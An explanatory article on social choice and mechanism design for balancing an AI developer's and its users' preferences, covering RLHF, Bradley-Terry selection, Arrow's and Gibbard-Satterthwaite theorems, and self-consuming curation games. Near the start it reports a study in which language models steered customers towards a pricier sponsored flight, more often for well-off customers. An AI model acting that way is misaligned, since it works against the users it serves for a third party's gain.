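# Combining a developer's objectives with its users' objectives in one AI system: social choice and mechanism design

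## The two parties, their rewards and the rules for combining them

Social choice theory studies rules for turning several parties' preferences into one decision. Mechanism design studies how to build such rules when the parties may lie about what they want. Economists developed both with elections, auctions and public spending in mind. Both also apply to AI systems, because a chatbot's developer and its users each have some influence over how it behaves and do not always want the same behaviour.

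Suppose a travel company's assistant can offer a customer a cheap flight, which the customer wants, or a more expensive one that earns the company a commission. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models in this position. They gave each model standing instructions that suggested but did not require favouring the sponsoring airlines, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight, at nearly twice the price, more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The booking service was simulated, so these rates show how the models respond to a suggestion from the company and may differ from what customers of a real service would encounter.

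Some chatbots do carry advertising, though. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI says its ads are labelled, are kept separate from the answers and do not influence them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* reported in February 2026. The same article noted that Anthropic had decided to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads. The interests of company and user also overlap considerably. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis of advertising and subscriptions on chatbot platforms, points out that better assistance makes the ads more valuable but also increases what users lose when ads get in the way. A company that pushes ads too hard risks losing the subscriptions and trust it depends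 on.

### Where each party selects

The two parties are the developer, which is the company, and the community, which is the people who use its model. Both curate the model's outputs, which means they select which ones to release, keep or use for training.

The developer makes the earlier and larger choices. It picks the training data, decides what training will reward, and chooses which version of the model to release. Users then rate answers, vote for one answer over another, and post outputs they like on the web, where the next round of data collection may pick them up.

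Sharing can work as a vote even when nobody thinks of it as one. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user asks for a larger version of the one they prefer. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how only the enlarged pictures went into a dataset called JourneyDB. A model trained on that dataset therefore learns only from the pictures users chose. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of loop as a formal game between an "Owner" and a "Public", which the next section discusses.

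### Rewards, and how developers learn them

A reward is a number that measures how much a party values an output. Developers rarely write rewards by hand, because hardly anyone can specify in advance what makes a good answer to every possible question. People are much better at comparing two answers, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method, has raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer trains a separate program, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks, and then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

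To get from picks to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward, and that a rater picks response 1 over response 2 with probability

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and e is about 2.718. Say the rewards are 1 and 0. Then the better response wins with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73%. If its reward were 2, it would win 88% of the time. Only the gap counts: rewards of 101 and 100 give 73% again. Training runs the calculation backwards. If raters chose one response in 73% of comparisons, the gap that fits best is 1. With many responses at once, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, training looks for the set of rewards that makes the recorded picks as probable as possible.

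The developer also chooses how strongly to optimise for the reward. Standard chatbot training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. In the ideal case, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of optimisation. If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, their probabilities become 73% and 27% when β is 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% when β is 5. At the higher setting, the chatbot almost always gives a response that raters preferred about three times in four.

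The same formula can describe curation. Bradley-Terry selection means picking one output from a pool with probability proportional to e raised to that output's reward. Ferbach and colleagues model the Midjourney users this way, with a pool of four pictures instead of two.

Selection has much larger effects when it repeats. In self-consuming training, the developer trains each new model largely on selected outputs of earlier ones. Suppose a model produces a good output (reward 1) and a poor one (reward 0) equally often, and someone selects one output from each random pair. A quarter of the pairs contain two good outputs and half are mixed. The good output is chosen in 73% of the mixed pairs, so good outputs make up 62% of the selected outputs. If the next model reproduces that share exactly, a second round raises it to 72%, a third to 82%, and ten rounds to over 99%. Ferbach and colleagues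 prove in general that when training uses only curated outputs, the model converges on the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, and the variation in reward disappears. If the developer mixes in real data at every step, rewards still rise, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the original data. Their proof assumes that all selection is based on a single reward.

### Four outputs

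A small example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. It has four possible outputs, which the two parties value as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's reward | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Community's reward | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the four outputs could be replies to the customer who wants a flight. In A the assistant recommends the sponsored flight and doesn't mention the cheaper one. In B it recommends the sponsored flight and shows both prices. In C it recommends the cheaper flight, with a labelled ad for the sponsored one underneath. In D it recommends the cheaper flight and shows no ad.

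A is easy to rule out because B is as good for the developer and better for the community. A is Pareto-dominated, which means that another output is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Choosing among B, C and D means trading one party's reward against the other's.

C has the highest sum in the bottom row, but adding the rows assumes that a point for the developer is worth the same as a point for the community. Nothing in the table guarantees this. Multiplying the developer's row by ten changes neither how the developer ranks the outputs nor which gambles among them it would accept, but it gives B the highest sum, at 10.3 against 9.9 for C. Multiplying the community's row by ten instead gives D the highest sum.

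Learning the rewards from data does not solve the problem. Bradley-Terry training sets the unit of reward by how consistently people choose, since a gap of 1 means the higher-reward option is chosen 73% of the time. A developer that filters outputs with a program, which decides the same way every time, would therefore appear to have enormous rewards at stake, while hurried users clicking half at random would appear to care very little. The fitted rewards measure consistency, which may have little to do with what either party stands to gain or lose.

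### What the two theories study

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the parties' preferences into one outcome, which may be a lottery. For example, adding the rewards picks C, while letting the community decide alone picks D. Social choice theory compares rules by stating conditions that a decent rule should meet and working out which rules meet them. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, separates rules that produce a complete joint ranking from rules that produce only a winner, and each kind has its own famous impossibility theorem.

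The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the one about rankings around 1950. He asked for a rule that turns the parties' rankings into one joint ranking, with ties allowed, and that meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every party ranks x above y, the joint ranking does too.
- The joint order of x and y depends only on how each party orders x and y, and not on where anyone places a third output.
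- There is no dictator, meaning a party whose strict preferences always become the joint ranking.

With at least two parties and at least three outputs, no rule meets all four.

The theorem holds even with only one developer and one community, and the proof for that case (leaving aside ties within a party's own ranking) is short. Suppose the developer prefers x to y and the community prefers y to x. By the third condition, the joint order of x and y must be the same wherever the parties rank z. Suppose x and y tie. Let the developer rank x, y, z and the community y, z, x. Both put y above z, so y ranks above z in the joint order, and so does x, since it is tied with y. Now let the developer rank x, z, y and the community z, y, x. Both put z above y, so z ranks above x in the joint order. But in both cases the developer prefers x to z and the community prefers z to x, so the joint order of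 x and z should not have changed. A tie is therefore impossible, and the joint order of x and y must follow one party's preference.

If the developer wins this dispute, then in the first pair of rankings x beats y and y beats z, so x beats z, although the community wants the opposite. The developer has therefore won the dispute over x and z too. Repeating this step with other orderings gives it every remaining pair, which makes it a dictator. The argument fails with only two outputs, where the rule "follow both parties when they agree and declare a tie when they don't" meets all four conditions.

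Arrow's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings. A weighted sum, which multiplies each party's reward by a fixed weight and adds the results, also uses the size of the rewards and so escapes the theorem, at the price of assuming a common scale. The Borda count, which gives each output points for its place in every ranking, escapes by breaking the third condition. (Reward models trained on comparisons come close to a Borda count, as the section on public leaderboards explains.)

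Mechanism design also considers that parties may misreport their rewards. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, repeat a common description of it as "inverse game theory", in which the designer starts from the outcome they want and looks for a game in which self-interested players will produce it. In the four-output example, adding up rewards gives the developer a reason to lie. If both parties are honest, C wins and the developer gets 0.9. If the developer claims that C is worth 0 to it, the sums become 1, 1.3, 0.9 and 1, so B wins and the developer gets 1. An and Du call the most a party could gain by lying its regret, which here is 0.1 for the developer. A rule is strategyproof when no party can gain by lying, whatever the preferences on either side. Users can misreport too, and *Aggregation* warns that raters who think certain answers will benefit them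 may rate strategically.

The second theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, concerns rules that pick one winner from the parties' reported rankings, without lotteries or payments. Suppose such a rule accepts every combination of rankings, and at least three outputs can each win under some combination. If the rule is strategyproof, then one party is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the outputs that can win.

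Two parties and three outputs are enough here as well. The argument relies on the fact that a strategyproof rule under which every output can win never picks an output if both parties prefer the same alternative. Suppose the developer reports the ranking x, y, z and the community reports y, x, z. The winner must be x or y, since both parties rank z last. Suppose it is x. Now the community changes its report to y, z, x. Output y cannot win, because a community whose true ranking is y, x, z could then gain by making this false report. Output z cannot win either, since both parties prefer y. So x still wins, even though the community now ranks it last. No other report from the community can make a different output win, because a community whose true ranking is y, z, x would then gain by lying. The developer is therefore sure of getting x whenever it ranks x first.

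If y had won, the same argument would have given the community a sure claim on y. Repeating the argument for the other pairs of outputs gives more sure claims, each belonging to either the developer or the community. But if the developer had a sure claim on x and the community had one on z, the rule could not satisfy both when each party ranked its own claim first, so all the claims must belong to the same party.

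Both theorems require the rule to handle every possible ranking, which is sometimes more than is needed. Suppose everyone knows that the outputs lie on a line from A, the most commercial, to D, the least, and that each party likes outputs less the further they are from its favourite. *Aggregation* presents a family of strategyproof rules for such preferences, which economists call single-peaked. One of these rules fixes a default output and picks the median of the default, the developer's favourite and the community's favourite. If the default is C, the developer's favourite is B and the community's is D, the rule picks C. The developer cannot move the result towards B by naming A instead, because C is still the median. However, someone has to choose the default, and that choice can change the result, since the rule would pick B if B were the default.

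### One community out of many users

The table gives the community a single row of numbers, but real users disagree with each other. Before combining the developer's preferences with the community's, one has to combine the preferences of millions of users into something one could call the community's preference.

Ordinary RLHF combines raters' preferences without much discussion. Training fits one reward to everybody's comparisons and, as Halpern and colleagues put it, treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. The editors of SIGecom Exchanges (2026), the newsletter that published their survey, call this step "voting in disguise".

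The vote may not produce a consistent ranking. If three users rank three responses as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no community ranking to combine with the developer's.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. If all users are indifferent between two responses, each response wins half the time. In a different population, a quarter of users might value the first response 6 points more, while the rest value the second about 0.7 points more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first response would again win about half the time, even though it is worth roughly one point more to this population on average. The developer sees the same data in both cases. Halpern and colleagues report that collecting two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, can reveal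 the mix of preferences under fairly mild assumptions, so developers lack some of this information because of how they gather feedback.

Solving all of that would still leave open how much say the developer should have. It would have almost none if it counted as one more rater among a million, and half if it counted as one of two parties. With two parties, a majority vote would tie whenever they disagreed. Arrow's conditions rule out a dictator but don't determine how much weight each side should have.

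The two problems also interact, because the developer's interests can affect some users more than others. In the flight experiment, Wu and colleagues varied whether the customer seemed well off. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to well-off customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49% of the time. A single average reward for "the community" would hide that difference. Falahati and colleagues treat the Public as one agent with one fixed reward, which they list as a limit of their model, so their results assume that users' preferences have already been combined.

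## The curation game between a model owner and its public

Ferbach and colleagues studied a loop in which every selection is based on the same reward. In a paper in the March 2026 AAAI conference proceedings, Falahati and colleagues extend that loop to two parties, the developer and the community, who select in turn. Their best-known claim is that when the two want different things, the developer determines which outputs can survive in the long run, and the community only chooses among those. Whether the developer has this much power depends on how users' choices get back into training, which the paper's equations leave unclear.

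### Selection with one reward

In both models, somebody draws a pool of K outputs from the current model and picks one by Bradley-Terry selection. An output's share among the picks equals its old share multiplied by a weight, H:

H(x) = average of K · e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r(y) over the other K − 1 outputs y in the pool)

The average is over all pools the model could produce. Without the factor K, the fraction is the probability that x wins its pool. An output that wins one time in K therefore has a weight of 1 and keeps its share, while an output that wins more often increases its share.

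In the four-output example, each output starts at 25% and the developer picks from pairs. Half of the time, a D output is paired with A or B, and the developer picks it with probability 27%. A quarter of the time it is paired with C, and the developer picks it with probability 29%. In the remaining quarter it is paired with another D, and each has a 50% chance. On average the developer picks it 33% of the time, so D's weight is 2 × 0.33, or 0.66, and its share falls from 25% to 17%.

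With a large pool, the denominator hardly varies from one pool to the next, and H(x) becomes e^r(x) divided by the average of e^r over the model's outputs. Each round of selection multiplies every output's share by e^r(x), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After t rounds, each output's share is proportional to its starting share times e^(t·r(x)). This is the formula for standard chatbot training from the previous section, with the strength of optimisation β equal to the number of rounds. Ferbach and colleagues point out that users who keep picking their favourite pictures affect the model in the same way as RLHF does, even though nobody has fitted a reward model.

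Real pools can be small, and Midjourney's has only four pictures. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the large-pool formula shrinks at least about as fast as √(log K / K) as the pool grows. Small pools also slow the process, because H can never exceed K, but they don't change its direction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that with any pool of two or more, a lower-reward output becomes less likely relative to a higher-reward one in every round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two outputs differ by 0.1, the paper's bound implies that the odds of the worse output relative to the better one fall by at least 2.7% per round in pools of four. In very large pools, they fall by 9.5%.

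Eventually only the highest-reward outputs remain, in the proportions in which the first model produced them. If the developer does all the selecting in the four-output example, A and B end up with half each. C disappears slowly because the developer values it almost as much. With large pools, it still has a 16% share after ten rounds and 0.3% after fifty. The developer is indifferent between A and B, so selection never favors B, even though B is better for the community.

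Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round their image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and they kept 2,500 by Bradley-Terry selection. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed a plane, planes dominated the output within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The classes' shares of the output still diverged, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A developer's quality filter could also favour some kinds of content unintentionally.

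When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the class shares stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off. With pools of four, the general proof that real data keeps the model near its starting point applies only when curated outputs make up less than a quarter of the training data.

### Adding the community

Falahati and colleagues give the community a selection of its own. Each round of their loop has four steps:

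1. The developer draws a pool from the current dataset and selects outputs according to its own reward.
2. The developer trains the next model on the selected outputs.
3. The community draws a pool from the new model and selects outputs according to the community's reward. In practice, users do this by upvoting, sharing and otherwise engaging with outputs.
4. The community's picks join the dataset, and the next round begins.

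Both selections follow the Bradley-Terry formula, though the two pools may differ in size. The analysis assumes that each new model reproduces the developer's selection exactly, that both rewards stay fixed, and that the original data eventually becomes a negligible part of the dataset.

The long-run outcome depends on each party's best outputs, meaning those with the highest reward for that party. In the four-output example, the developer's best outputs are A and B, and the community's only best output is D. The paper treats three cases, in which the two sets of best outputs are identical, partly overlap or have nothing in common.

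If the sets are identical, the model converges on that shared set (Theorem 1). The share of outputs more than any given distance from the set shrinks at least exponentially, and the outputs inside it keep their starting proportions to one another. If the parties agree on a single best output, the model converges to producing only that output. Falahati and colleagues call this the "consensus trap" and suggest that a healthy system may need some disagreement between developers and users.

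If the sets overlap but aren't identical, only the outputs in both sets survive (Theorem 3). Suppose the community valued B at 1, as much as D. B would then be the only output that both parties rated best, and A, C and D would disappear. The paper calls this a "lowest common denominator" effect. The name is harsh, since both parties get their maximum reward, but the loop does lose variety. D would disappear because the developer doesn't want it, even though users like it as much as B.

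If the sets don't overlap, as in the original example, the developer's preferences take priority (Theorem 4). Outputs outside the developer's best die out exponentially, and among those best outputs, the community's favourites eventually displace the rest. In the example, the community prefers B to A, so only B remains.

All three results follow from the rule of keeping whichever of the developer's favourite outputs the community likes most. When the developer and the community share some favourites, only the shared ones are kept. For a given set of developer favourites, full agreement therefore preserves the whole set, while disagreement may preserve only part of it. Agreement may make the model converge faster, but these theorems give no reason to think that disagreement would leave it with more variety.

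### Honest selection and the order of moves

The rule is a serial dictatorship, in which one party takes its best outputs and the next party chooses only among those. Falahati and colleagues prove that in their model neither party can gain by selecting according to a false reward, whatever the other party does (Theorem 6), and the serial dictatorship explains why. An honest developer already ends up with outputs worth 1 to it, the most it can get. The community cannot change which outputs the developer allows through, so if it pretended to prefer A to B, it would only get A instead of B.

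This fits the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the previous section, under which a strategyproof rule for three or more outputs must have a dictator, here the developer. The rule gives neither party a reason to misreport, but users get only 0.3 from B, while C would have given both parties 0.9.

The order of moves matters a great deal under such a rule. If the community went first, its only best output would be D, and the developer would have nothing left to decide. The developer's reward would fall from 1 to 0 and the community's would rise from 0.3 to 1. Theorem 7 generalises the problem. It concerns asymmetric mechanisms in which the parties act one after the other, and it lists three properties that no such mechanism can combine:

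- The outcome is the same whichever party goes first.
- The outcome is not Pareto-dominated.
- The outcome is unique and does not depend on the starting model or on how ties are broken.

Falahati (2026) covers the same game in a master's thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, and also concludes that the order in which preferences are applied is critical.

### How users' choices get back into training

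It is not obvious why going first should matter in a loop that never ends, because the developer and the community alternate after the first round whichever of them started. A calculation with large pools makes the difficulty precise. Falahati and colleagues do not report this calculation, which is an independent check based on the equations in the conference paper.

Suppose the community's picks become the pool for the next round. The developer's selection multiplies each output's share by e raised to the developer's reward, and the community's selection multiplies it by e raised to the community's reward. A full round therefore multiplies the share by e raised to the sum of the two rewards, whichever selection comes first, and the shares are then rescaled to total 100%. The output with the highest sum, C with 1.8, ends up with nearly the whole pool. If all four outputs start at 25%, C has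 40% after one round and 99% after ten.

If only the developer's picks affect the next round, the loop is the same as one in which the developer does all the selecting. A and B survive in equal shares, and the community cannot break the tie between them. Taken literally, the paper's equations for the first two steps describe this case. They multiply the old model's shares by the developer's weight to get the new model, and the community's weight does not appear. The community's picks do enter the dataset in step 4, but they have no effect because the paper treats the developer's next pool as though it came from the model itself.

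Neither version leads to B alone, as Theorem 4 claims.

| How the loop works | Surviving outputs | Developer's reward | Community's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer's picks feed the next pool | A and B, half each | 1 | 0.15 |
| Theorem 4 | B | 1 | 0.3 |
| Both selections feed the next pool | C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Of the other two theorems, Theorem 1 holds in both versions. Theorem 3 holds if both selections feed the next pool, because an output that both parties rate best also has the highest possible sum. It fails if only the developer's picks count, because all of the developer's best outputs then survive, including those the community dislikes.

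This calculation shows that the developer's advantage cannot come only from moving first. Theorem 4 could still hold in some version of the model, because the conference paper leaves the proofs to an extended version, and a proof there could rely on an assumption about step 4 that the printed equations do not contain.

B can win if the developer selects much more strongly than the community, for example by selecting several times in a row before the community selects once. With six developer selections, B and C tie at a total of 6.3. With seven, B wins by 7.3 to 7.2. No fixed number guarantees this kind of result, though, since an output only slightly worse for the developer and much better for the community would still win. Theorem 4 describes the extreme case, in which the developer uses a program to discard all but its top-rated outputs. C then never reaches the community, so users can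 choose only between A and B.

The honesty result also depends on this. If both selections count equally, the developer can make B take over by treating C as worthless, as it could under a rule that added up the reported rewards.

#### Small pools and growing datasets

In the four-output example, these conclusions also hold for small pools. If both selections feed the next round, C gains at least 11% on each of the other outputs in every round, for any pool size of two or more and whichever party goes first. C therefore always takes over eventually.

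When rewards differ more, the starting model can determine the outcome in small pools. Suppose output X is worth 3 to the developer and nothing to the community, while Y is worth nothing to the developer and 3.2 to the community. In large pools, Y wins because its total reward is higher. But suppose both parties select from pairs, and the model starts out producing almost only X. In each round, the developer's selection cuts Y's small share by about 90%, and the community's selection can at most double what is left, so Y never catches up. If the model had started out producing almost only Y, X would have failed in the same way. The developer could therefore get its preferred output by releasing a first model that mostly produces X, even though users have equal say in every later round.

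Step 4 adds the community's picks to the existing data and removes nothing, so if every round adds the same number of picks, each new batch is a smaller part of the total. When the developer draws its pool from this growing dataset, C still takes over, but far more slowly than at the exponential rates in the theorems. Once C dominates, ten times as many rounds reduce B's odds against it by only about 60%. A developer that trains only on recent picks would reach the same outcome much sooner.

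### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues also prove that the loop cannot have three attractive properties at once whenever the two parties' best outputs differ (Theorem 5). The properties are:

- **Full coverage.** Outputs that only the developer rates best keep a positive share for ever, and so do outputs that only the community rates best.
- **Symmetric influence.** Exchanging the two parties' rewards leaves the outcome unchanged.
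- **Independence of the starting distribution.** Any two first models that can produce every output lead to the same result.

They conclude that designers must choose which property to give up, and so accept uniformity, unequal influence or a lasting dependence on early conditions.

However, this mechanism doesn't offer designers that choice, because it never provides full coverage. The paper's theorems imply that the model keeps only the outputs the parties share if their best outputs overlap, and only outputs from the developer's set if they don't. The large-pool calculation gives a different winner but no more coverage, because C, which is neither party's favourite, displaces A, B and D.

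Giving up either of the other properties doesn't produce coverage. When both selections count, the four-output example already has symmetric influence, and the outcome is C for every first model that can produce C. The designer has to change the mechanism to get coverage. For example, Falahati and colleagues show in their later paper that choosing at random whose preference selects the data can keep both parties' favourites in the model under certain conditions.

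Fresh data can also provide coverage. Suppose half of the training data in every round is new and spread evenly over the four outputs, and both parties select the other half from large pools. By the same kind of independent calculation, the model settles at about 42% C, 22% B, and 18% each for A and D. A first model that produces only D leads to the same shares, and exchanging the parties' rewards doesn't change them. All three properties hold. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, but only because the theorem assumes that the original data fades away and nothing replaces it.

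Fresh data also gives influence to whoever supplies it. If the new material contained no D, D would still die out, however much users liked it. Wei and colleagues develop a method for choosing which outside data to add, and how much, so that the loop settles on an outcome with a required level of diversity at the lowest data-collection cost. In practice the developer would usually make that choice, since it assembles the training set.

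### Circles and short sentences

Falahati and colleagues ran two experiments and found outcomes in line with their theorems. In one experiment, outputs are points in a plane, and each party has its own circle of radius 1. The party values a point inside its circle at 1 and a point outside at minus twice the point's distance from the edge.

The experiment began with 1,000 points spread evenly over a square with sides of 10. In each of 100 rounds, the developer selected 100 points. The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to that selection and generated 200 new points from it. The community then selected 50 of the new points, which joined the training data. When the developer's and the community's circles were identical, the points gathered inside them. When the centres were 1.5 apart, the points gathered in the overlap.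 When the centres were 3 apart, the circles no longer touched, and the points gathered in the part of the developer's circle that the community liked best.

This last result is weaker evidence for Theorem 4 than it looks, because the set-up contains nothing like output C. Every point on the line between the separated circles has a total reward of −2. The nearest point of either circle has a total of −1, because the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge. (The theorems assume continuous rewards, so they don't strictly cover this case.) Compromise is therefore the worst option on that line, and the developer's nearest point ties with the community's.

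The developer's high satisfaction isn't conclusive either, because the model's outputs come straight after the developer's selection. The developer values its own nearest point at 1 and the community's at −2, and its selection used a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the effect of that gap. Even if the dataset were split evenly between those two points, one selection from a large pool would favour the developer's point by e⁶ to 1, or about 400 to 1. A more informative experiment would include points that both parties value at 0.9 and report the dataset separately from the model's outputs. It would also need to run for longer, because the original points still made up a sixth of the data at the end if the researchers kept them all, as step 4 implies.

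The other experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and preferences about reply length. It began with 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. In each round the developer selected 1,000 sentences and trained the model on them for two passes. The model then generated 2,000 replies, and the community selected 1,000 of those.

The paper's description of the experiment and the caption of its results figure give different accounts of the parties' preferences, and agree only on the case where those preferences are identical.

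| Case | Word counts in the description | Word counts in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Both parties 4 | Both parties 4 |
| Overlapping | Developer 2–4, community 4–6 | Developer 1–3, community 3–5 |
| Nothing in common | Developer 1–3, community 5–6 | Developer 3–4, community 5–6 |

When the developer and the public had identical preferences, replies reached four words within ten rounds. When their preferences partly overlapped, replies settled at around three to four words. When their preferences had nothing in common, replies first moved towards the developer's range, then became somewhat longer and settled at around four words.

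The discrepancy matters most in the last case. If the developer wanted three or four words, a four-word reply is the developer's favourite that comes closest to what the community wanted, as Theorem 4 predicts. If the developer wanted one to three words, a four-word reply is a compromise that fully satisfies neither party, which would count against the theorem. The paper's discussion of the results also gives the developer's range as three to four, so the caption is probably correct. But the reported figures are averages, and an average of four words could come from a mixture of three-word and five-word replies.

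### The first model and changing preferences

Building the first model also gives the developer an advantage, regardless of how the community's picks re-enter training. Selection can only multiply existing shares, so an output that the first model never produces stays at zero unless somebody adds it from outside. If the first version of the travel assistant never recommended a cheap flight without an ad, users could not introduce that reply by voting. The theorems do not cover this case. Even the condition about independence of the starting distribution compares only first models that can produce every output.

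The first model may also influence what users want later. Falahati and colleagues assume fixed preferences and name this as a limitation. Wei and colleagues let preferences change. In their model, users select outputs that match their current preferences, the developer retrains on those outputs, and the users' preferences then shift part of the way towards the new model's typical output. They cite evidence that people who write with a biased AI assistant change their opinions on the topic afterwards.

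When training uses only curated outputs, the loop can end with almost any single output, if no other output has the same features. An output takes over permanently if it starts with a large enough share of the model's outputs and users' preferences are already close enough to it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". If enough outside data enters in every round, lock-in disappears, and the model and its users reach the same end point wherever they start.

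Only the users select in this model, so it cannot show how much power a developer would have against them. But it suggests that measuring satisfaction at the end of the process could be misleading. Suppose the travel company launches an assistant that nearly always gives reply B, with the sponsored flight first and both prices shown. Customers who get used to it might come to value B more than D, the reply without an ad. The company and its customers would then agree on B, and a survey would find the customers satisfied, even though they had preferred D before the assistant existed.

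## Choosing at random whose preference selects the training data

A developer and its users could also settle their disagreements by random dictatorship, a lottery that picks one party and selects that party's favourite output. Neither party gains by lying, because a party's report only matters if it wins the draw, and then it does best by naming its real favourite. However, the rule never selects a compromise that is neither party's favourite. In the four-output example, the developer would pick A or B and the community would pick D. With equal chances of winning the draw, the developer would get 0.5 on average and the community at most 0.65, while C would give each 0.9 for certain.

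In their second paper on curation, published at ICML 2026, Falahati and colleagues add a lottery of this kind to self-consuming training. They prove that the model can keep producing both parties' favourites indefinitely, in roughly the proportions the lottery sets, if the parties' preferences differ enough. The paper's two rewards are generic (one example is realism and artistic expression), so treating them as the developer's and the community's is an application of the results. In a thesis that compares the lottery with the game in which the parties take turns, Falahati concludes that alignment is a mechanism design problem, because how preferences are combined determines whether a model collapses, compromises or stays varied.

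### How the lottery changes the update

Each example in the next training set comes from a separate draw:

1. The current model generates a pool of outputs.
2. A lottery chooses the developer's reward with probability q, or the community's with probability 1 − q.
3. Bradley-Terry selection picks one output from the pool according to the chosen reward.

The developer trains the next model on these picks. With large pools, each output's share changes as follows:

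new share = old share × (q · e^r₁ / Z₁ + (1 − q) · e^r₂ / Z₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the output's rewards for the developer and the community, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over all the model's outputs.

When the parties take turns, every output has to get through both selections, so the two factors multiply. The lottery averages them, so an output that one party loves can survive even if the other dislikes it, since the other party has no say in some of the selections.

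In an independent calculation with two outputs, X is worth 2 to the developer and 0 to the community, Y is worth 0 to the developer and 2 to the community, and q is 50%. If X starts with a 20% share, the developer's selections alone would raise it to 65% and the community's alone would cut it to 3%, so the new share is the average, 34%. The next two rounds bring it to 43% and 47%, and it then settles at 50%. It settles there from any other starting share too, as long as the first model produces both outputs.

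This result has all three properties in the impossibility theorem from the previous section: both parties' favourites survive, exchanging the rewards changes nothing, and the starting model doesn't matter. Falahati and colleagues state the theorem for every recursive mechanism based on Bradley-Terry selection, but the lottery is a counterexample, so the theorem can only apply to selection in turns.

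The timing of the lottery also matters. If the developer drew lots once per round and used the winning reward for every pick in that round, then by a similar calculation the model would eventually produce almost only the output with the highest weighted sum of rewards, with weights q and 1 − q. When q is 50%, X and Y have equal weighted sums, so the model would swing unpredictably between producing mostly X and mostly Y.

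### From a chance of selecting to a share of the outputs

A party that makes 30% of the selections doesn't necessarily get 30% of the outputs. When the developer's reward is in use, Bradley-Terry selection still sometimes picks the community's favourite, and the reverse happens as well. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage. If the developer values its own favourites Δ₁ more than the community's, they measure the leakage in its selections by

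κ₁ = e^(−(Δ₁ − 2ε))

where ε is how far an output may fall short of the maximum and still count as a favourite. κ₂ is the same quantity for the community. Once all other outputs have disappeared, the long-run share of the developer's favourites, if it settles, lies between

(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) and q / (1 − κ₂)

If the gaps are 2, ε = 0 and q = 50%, the share must lie between 42% and 58%. Both bounds approach q as the gaps grow. The paper proves that neither side's favourites can disappear if κ₁ < q < 1 − κ₂.

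With only two outputs and the same gap Δ for both parties, the exact share of the developer's favourite is (q(e^Δ + 1) − 1) / (e^Δ − 1), or zero if that number is negative. The community's share follows the same formula, with the community's chance of selecting in place of q.

| Chance of selecting | Long-run share, gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 25% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
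| 40% | 28% | 37% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A and D in the four-output example have a gap of 1. If the travel company's assistant could give only those two replies, and the company let its customers make a quarter of the selections, the reply without an ad would eventually disappear. Customers would need to make more than 27% of the selections to keep it.

These figures are for large pools. In small pools, the weaker party needs a larger share of the selections to keep its output. With a gap of 1 and pools of four, as at Midjourney, it needs more than 38%. The method fails with pairs. If both parties have the same gap and q is 50%, the gain from one party's selections cancels the loss from the other's, so the shares stay wherever they started. At any other value of q, the party with more selections takes over completely. When q is 50%, pools of three or more are enough to keep both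 outputs.

Pairs are the usual format for collecting human feedback, so this is a serious limit. Falahati and colleagues prove their convergence results for large pools. They separately tested pool sizes from 16 to 1,024 and found that changes were slower and noisier in the smallest pools, while results were nearly identical from 256 upwards.

### What happens to compromises

The proof that only the parties' favourites survive assumes that every other output loses share in every round. In an appendix, Falahati and colleagues explain that an output supported by both rewards would break this assumption, and the analysis should then treat it as another group of surviving outputs. C is such an output. The independent calculations in this part show when a compromise wins.

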